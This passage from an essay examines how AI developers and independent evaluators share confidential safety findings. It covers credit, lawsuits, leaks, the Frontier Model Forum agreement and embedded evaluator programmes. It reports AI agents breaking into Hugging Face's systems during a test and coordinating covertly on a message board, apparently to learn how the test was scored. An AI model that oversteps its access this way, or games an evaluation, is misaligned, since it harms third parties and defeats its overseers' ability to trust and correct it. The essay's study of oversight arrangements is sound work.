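Laboratory D might refuse to use even an intermediary that leaked nothing, because submitting its finding could lose it the credit, invite a lawsuit or get an employee into trouble. A system for judging secrets must address these worries too, or holders won't submit their secrets to it.

### Proving who was first

The uranium committee protected authors' credit by promising them their original dates. D can get similar protection without trusting a committee. It writes down its finding, adds a long random number, and publishes a hash of the two together somewhere reliably dated, such as a newspaper. If another laboratory announces the finding three years later, D reveals the text and the random number. Anyone can then recalculate the hash and see that D had written the text by the date the hash appeared.

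Scientists did something similar long before computers. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as the jumbled letters "ceiiinosssttuv". Two years later he rearranged them into Latin for "as the extension, so the force".

A hash proves that D had written the text, but not that D had done the experiment. D could also have published hashes of 1,000 guesses and revealed only the one that turned out to be right. A register that numbered each laboratory's entries would expose this trick, but it would also show outsiders how many secrets each laboratory thought it had.

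The hash is also useless while the finding stays secret. A young researcher who needs a job next year can't expect much from listing it on a CV. A review panel could write to employers that the researcher had done important confidential work, but the employers would have to trust the panel.

### Lawsuits, employers and competitors

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit through which leading AI developers work on safety, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties or legal liability. It recommends keeping voluntary sharing separate from compulsory incident reporting. A company will say less in a private discussion if what it says could force it to file an official report.

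American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator normally waives the penalty if they report promptly, but not for accidents, crimes or deliberate violations. A holder would be most afraid to discuss cases like these, and a law that protected such disclosures would also protect negligence.

A court can sometimes demand an intermediary's files even if the intermediary has promised confidentiality. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". In the best known, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Companies facing such lawsuits have good reason to be careful about what they write for outsiders.

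Employees have a further problem because the secret usually belongs to their employer. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is right, that fear could discourage others from contacting an intermediary.

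An employer can reduce the uncertainty by stating in advance whom its staff may consult and about what, but it can leave out the subjects that would embarrass it most.

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to fix prices or restrict supply. If the five laboratories were companies, a joint decision to withhold a finding could look like an agreement to keep a product off the market. Using an intermediary doesn't remove the problem, since companies can also collude through a third party.

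The usual remedy is for holders to limit what they share. In *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Frontier Model Forum says it spent a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on the scope of sharing and the legal protections for it. By its own assessment, the Forum's system, which mainly covers security flaws and threats, complies with competition law. A joint promise to delay a product would be much harder to defend under that law.

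### Fear of the intermediary

Holders also have to consider that whoever receives the secret might leak it. Conjecture, an AI company that published its internal rules on hazardous information, calculates that if each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping all its secrets, there is a 21% chance that all 30 do.

An intermediary that serves many holders is also an attractive target for thieves. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reads confidential records from several developers. In 2026 it disclosed that attackers had stolen a digital key that gave access to public models, and had later systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information.

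A holder can keep its files on its own premises and have the intermediary's staff read them there. This reduces the number of copies, but it also lets the holder decide which files the staff see, which computers they use and when they have to leave. Each of these controls gives others less reason to trust the intermediary's verdict.

### A hub that nobody wanted to run

A 2022 forum post, *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, proposed an independent hub for AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It describes a hypothetical independent researcher who finds a trick that makes a model behave better but also makes any model much faster to train. Safety researchers should know about the trick, but companies racing to build more powerful models would want it too. The researcher has no trusted contacts in the field and doesn't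 know whom to tell.

In another example, an employee finds something useful for safety that the company won't pursue because it doesn't improve its products. The company won't release it either, in case that reveals its future plans.

Anyone could have submitted anything to the hub, from a question to a complete paper with its data and code, but getting access to read submissions would have been much harder. Each item could have its own access rules, which might exclude employees of a rival company, and only a handful of people would see the most sensitive material. Since most contributors couldn't search the hub, some readers would have to check new submissions, give advice and put people in touch.

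The hub was not meant for the most dangerous secrets, so the proposal didn't require extreme security. According to the proposal, a thief could much more easily hire a senior researcher away from a rival for a lot of money than stage a kidnapping. A more practical worry was that the confidentiality contracts might "taint" readers. An employer could fear that someone who had read a competitor's secrets would bring legal trouble to any similar project.

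The proposal's author then asked about a dozen people in the field. They generally thought the hub might be useful if it became widely used, but it didn't solve a problem any of them had. Nobody was enthusiastic about doing the work of connecting people. The author also came to expect that people at large organisations would put in the hub only what they were willing to publish openly. The author concluded that the gap was real but that this design didn't fill it well.

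A dozen people is a small sample, and those established in a field can often ask a colleague. The hub would have been most useful to people without such contacts. One commenter still believed that a simpler version with one shared space and no elaborate permissions would find users. But that version would have left out the coordinators who were supposed to help people outside the space.

A smaller idea from biosecurity is an advice line that newcomers could text to ask a trusted expert whether something is hazardous and where, if anywhere, they could discuss it. This would take less work than a hub, but the experts are short of time and don't agree on what counts as hazardous. A written guide could answer the common questions and leave the expert more time for unusual ones.

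Conjecture avoided the shortage of volunteers by making the work part of somebody's job. Its policy, which covers discoveries that could speed up the development of powerful AI, has three levels of secrecy:

| Level | Who may know | Who must agree to move it to the next level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals | Everyone on the project and the coordinator |
| Private | Named groups, such as the whole company or another laboratory | Everyone on the project and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
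| Public | Anyone | |

Conjecture's coordinator knows about every secret and private project at the company. When Conjecture works with another organisation on one of these projects, each side's coordinator has access to it. The company dismisses anyone who leaks on purpose, including senior leaders.

Connor Leahy, who ran Conjecture, was the first coordinator. He also decided whether a leak was deliberate, and if he came under suspicion, the next person in line would decide. The policy therefore depended heavily on a few insiders. Trusted outsiders might have balanced this, but Conjecture was still looking for them when it published the policy. Like the hub, Conjecture needed busy experts to read other people's secrets.

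Holders would need less protection if they could trust their listeners to keep ideas secret. *Don't Share Information Exfohazardous on Others' AI-Risk Models* proposes that if D tells A about an idea that D considers hazardous, A should keep it secret even if A thinks D is wrong. A may share the idea only if it already knew it or later finds it independently. Without this rule, any listener who thought the idea was safe could release it, which would be another case of the unilateralist's curse.

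A commenter suggested that if A would have found the idea alone within a week, it should have to wait only a week. Both versions make it easy for A to deceive itself. After hearing D's idea, A may look in a direction it would otherwise have ignored, find the same thing and believe it made the discovery independently.

### Secrets that nobody can check

People may refuse to share real secrets, but they can also gain money and influence by claiming secrets that are worthless or don't exist. If they say their work is too dangerous to show anyone, critics can't check the claim.

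Even honest people can cause this problem. Suppose biosecurity advocates want governments to stockpile powered respirators for 1% of the world's population. At $500 each, the 80 million respirators would cost $40 billion and last only about five years. A finance ministry would reasonably ask what kind of attack could justify the expense, but the advocates may think the answer is too dangerous to give. Within the field, junior researchers can end up repeating a short list of approved ideas because their seniors won't explain the reasoning behind them.

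One partial answer is to separate funding from authority. A funder can pay someone with a strong public record to work on hidden ideas without letting that person's hidden conclusions decide what others should do.

People can also give evidence that they have a secret without telling it. They can demonstrate what the secret lets them do, let an independent expert examine it, or publish other work that is impressive in the same way. Such evidence has to be strong, because false claims may greatly outnumber true ones. Suppose that 200 researchers each claim an important secret and two really have one. If a test passes 80% of the real holders and 5% of the others, the chance that someone who passes really has a secret is

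(2 × 0.8) / (2 × 0.8 + 198 × 0.05) = 1.6 / 11.5 = 14%

Passing a second, independent test of the same quality would raise this to 72%.

These methods also have drawbacks. A demonstration reveals that something is possible, and consulting an expert means one more person reads the idea. Good public work reveals nothing dangerous, but it proves only that the holder is capable.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

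Rival AI developers have most of these worries at once. They hold information that could help criminals, they compete for customers and staff, and regulators are watching them. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum nevertheless signed a voluntary agreement to share some of this information. In testimony to a US congressional subcommittee, Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, listed its six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

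The agreement covers three kinds of information: flaws in AI models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that make a model ignore its safeguards); threats, such as signs that someone is trying to break into a company's systems; and "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help make a biological weapon. Companies that receive information may use it only for listed purposes related to safety and security, such as testing their own models or improving their defences.

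Information about capabilities comes closest to D's problem. A company that finds its model can do something dangerous can warn its rivals to check theirs. But the rivals also learn that the ability is achievable, and their researchers will still know this even if a rule limits how they may use the information. The Forum's published descriptions also include no procedure for deciding together whether to release something.

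Most of what is known about the agreement's use comes from the Frontier Model Forum itself. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. It also reports that the Forum has used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for requests in biology and cybersecurity that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. The Forum says that sharing led to concrete improvements in its first year, but gives no example of a flaw that a member fixed and no count of reports.

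A forum comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, notes that the Forum's full agreement is not public, so outsiders can't tell how it is enforced, if at all. Its author still thinks a private channel could help, because a company's lawyers may let it show competitors safety research that they wouldn't let it publish.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may also share information most readily when they have a common commercial interest. A web article titled *Frontier Model Forum* cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect Chinese companies copying their models. If the report is accurate, it shows that rivals can cooperate through the Forum, but not that they would disclose a discovery that helped a competitor and embarrassed their own company.

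### METR and the Hugging Face attack

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what a human reader can learn from a company's confidential records, and on what terms. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, but many found a way to exchange messages on a message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

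The three investigators, two from METR and one from another research organisation, had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI first planned to host them for two days. When they raised questions and reported gaps, it gave them fuller data and invited them back twice, which brought their time on its premises to six days.

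OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and could redact anything that was not already public. The investigators quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their private report. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 of them in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They say they noted in the report any other removal that was important to their conclusions.

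METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues also admit that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their main conclusions. Readers can't tell how different the report would otherwise have been, but its findings probably deserve more confidence than its tone.

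METR had already tried something closer to the problem of the five laboratories. Several developers each gave it confidential information and access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each developer, asked what it could disclose, and then published a single report covering them all, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). This let each company protect its secrets while the public got an assessment that drew on several companies' records.

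### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. The evaluators would have access like an employee's, so that they could follow a model's development instead of testing only the finished product.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said that it had started giving a METR team such access in October and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic said it could not make all its safety information public because some would help malicious people and some was commercially sensitive.

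Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already had a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, but a valuable partnership can also make an evaluator reluctant to give bad news.

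OpenAI set out its own principles in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. The table shows what each will study and one important limit on its work.

| Organisation | Subject | Limit |
|---|---|---|
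| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a type of training by trial and error | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
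| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers |

This access is less than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. An NPR report, reposted as HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), quotes a safety researcher who says none of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

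In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of organisations at the end of November but judged that the programme didn't meet Altman's commitment. Transluce's six weeks were to begin in early December, so its findings can't show whether limited access was enough before 2027.

### Who can dismiss the evaluator

In each of these arrangements, the company being examined decided who got access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI in many cases also approves individual team members and chooses which of its staff they may speak to. Some screening is reasonable because the evaluators will see valuable secrets, but a company can also use it to reject the people most likely to find fault.

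Refusing payment gives an evaluator some independence. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. But the evaluator must then find other money for salaries, and few organisations can raise as much as METR, which gained commitments of about $71 million in six months. An unpaid evaluator may also hope for later rewards, such as being bought by a developer. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

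A company can get rid of an unwelcome evaluator by not inviting it back. Transluce has some protection during its pilot because it can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted report. The evidence therefore reaches people who can overrule the managers, but they still belong to the organisation under examination.

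Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told Apollo. Readers can therefore learn that evidence is missing, even though they can't see it.

A sturdier arrangement would have several companies pay into a common fund for a fixed number of years and an outside board appoint the evaluators. No single company could then dismiss them for an unfavorable report. The companies might still press the board together if they all disliked the findings, and the fund would not oblige any company to open its files. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence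 on companies' decisions.

A law could require holders to give such institutions access. American air accident investigators can demand records even from an airline that disliked their last report, so they have less need to stay on good terms with airlines. But companies would probably respond to compulsory access by involving more lawyers and speaking less frankly, and a holder might put less of a dangerous idea in writing. Compulsory access therefore works better for investigating past incidents than for getting early, voluntary warnings about new ideas.

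### The case for openness

Publishing would avoid many of these difficulties. The author gets credit at once, no custodian can lose the file, and anyone can check whether the claimed danger is real. Rivals don't have to wonder what a private group has agreed. Even Conjecture, which keeps new projects secret by default if they could conceivably advance AI capabilities, accepts that sharing makes researchers more effective and stops them from duplicating work. It describes most ideas as food for thought rather than solutions.

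Fear of spreading hazards can lead researchers to abandon work before they have any finding to publish. In the discussion of the alignment hub, its author mentioned dropping several lines of research because they touched on questionable material that was not widely known. No review panel would have seen that work, and nobody knows whether it would have done more harm than good.

Holders should keep a finding secret only if they have a specific reason, such as a plausible way for someone to misuse it. When they do, the institution that keeps the secret can still be open about its own conduct. Transluce has promised to report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum could publish how many warnings its members exchange each year and how many lead to a fix, without describing the flaws.
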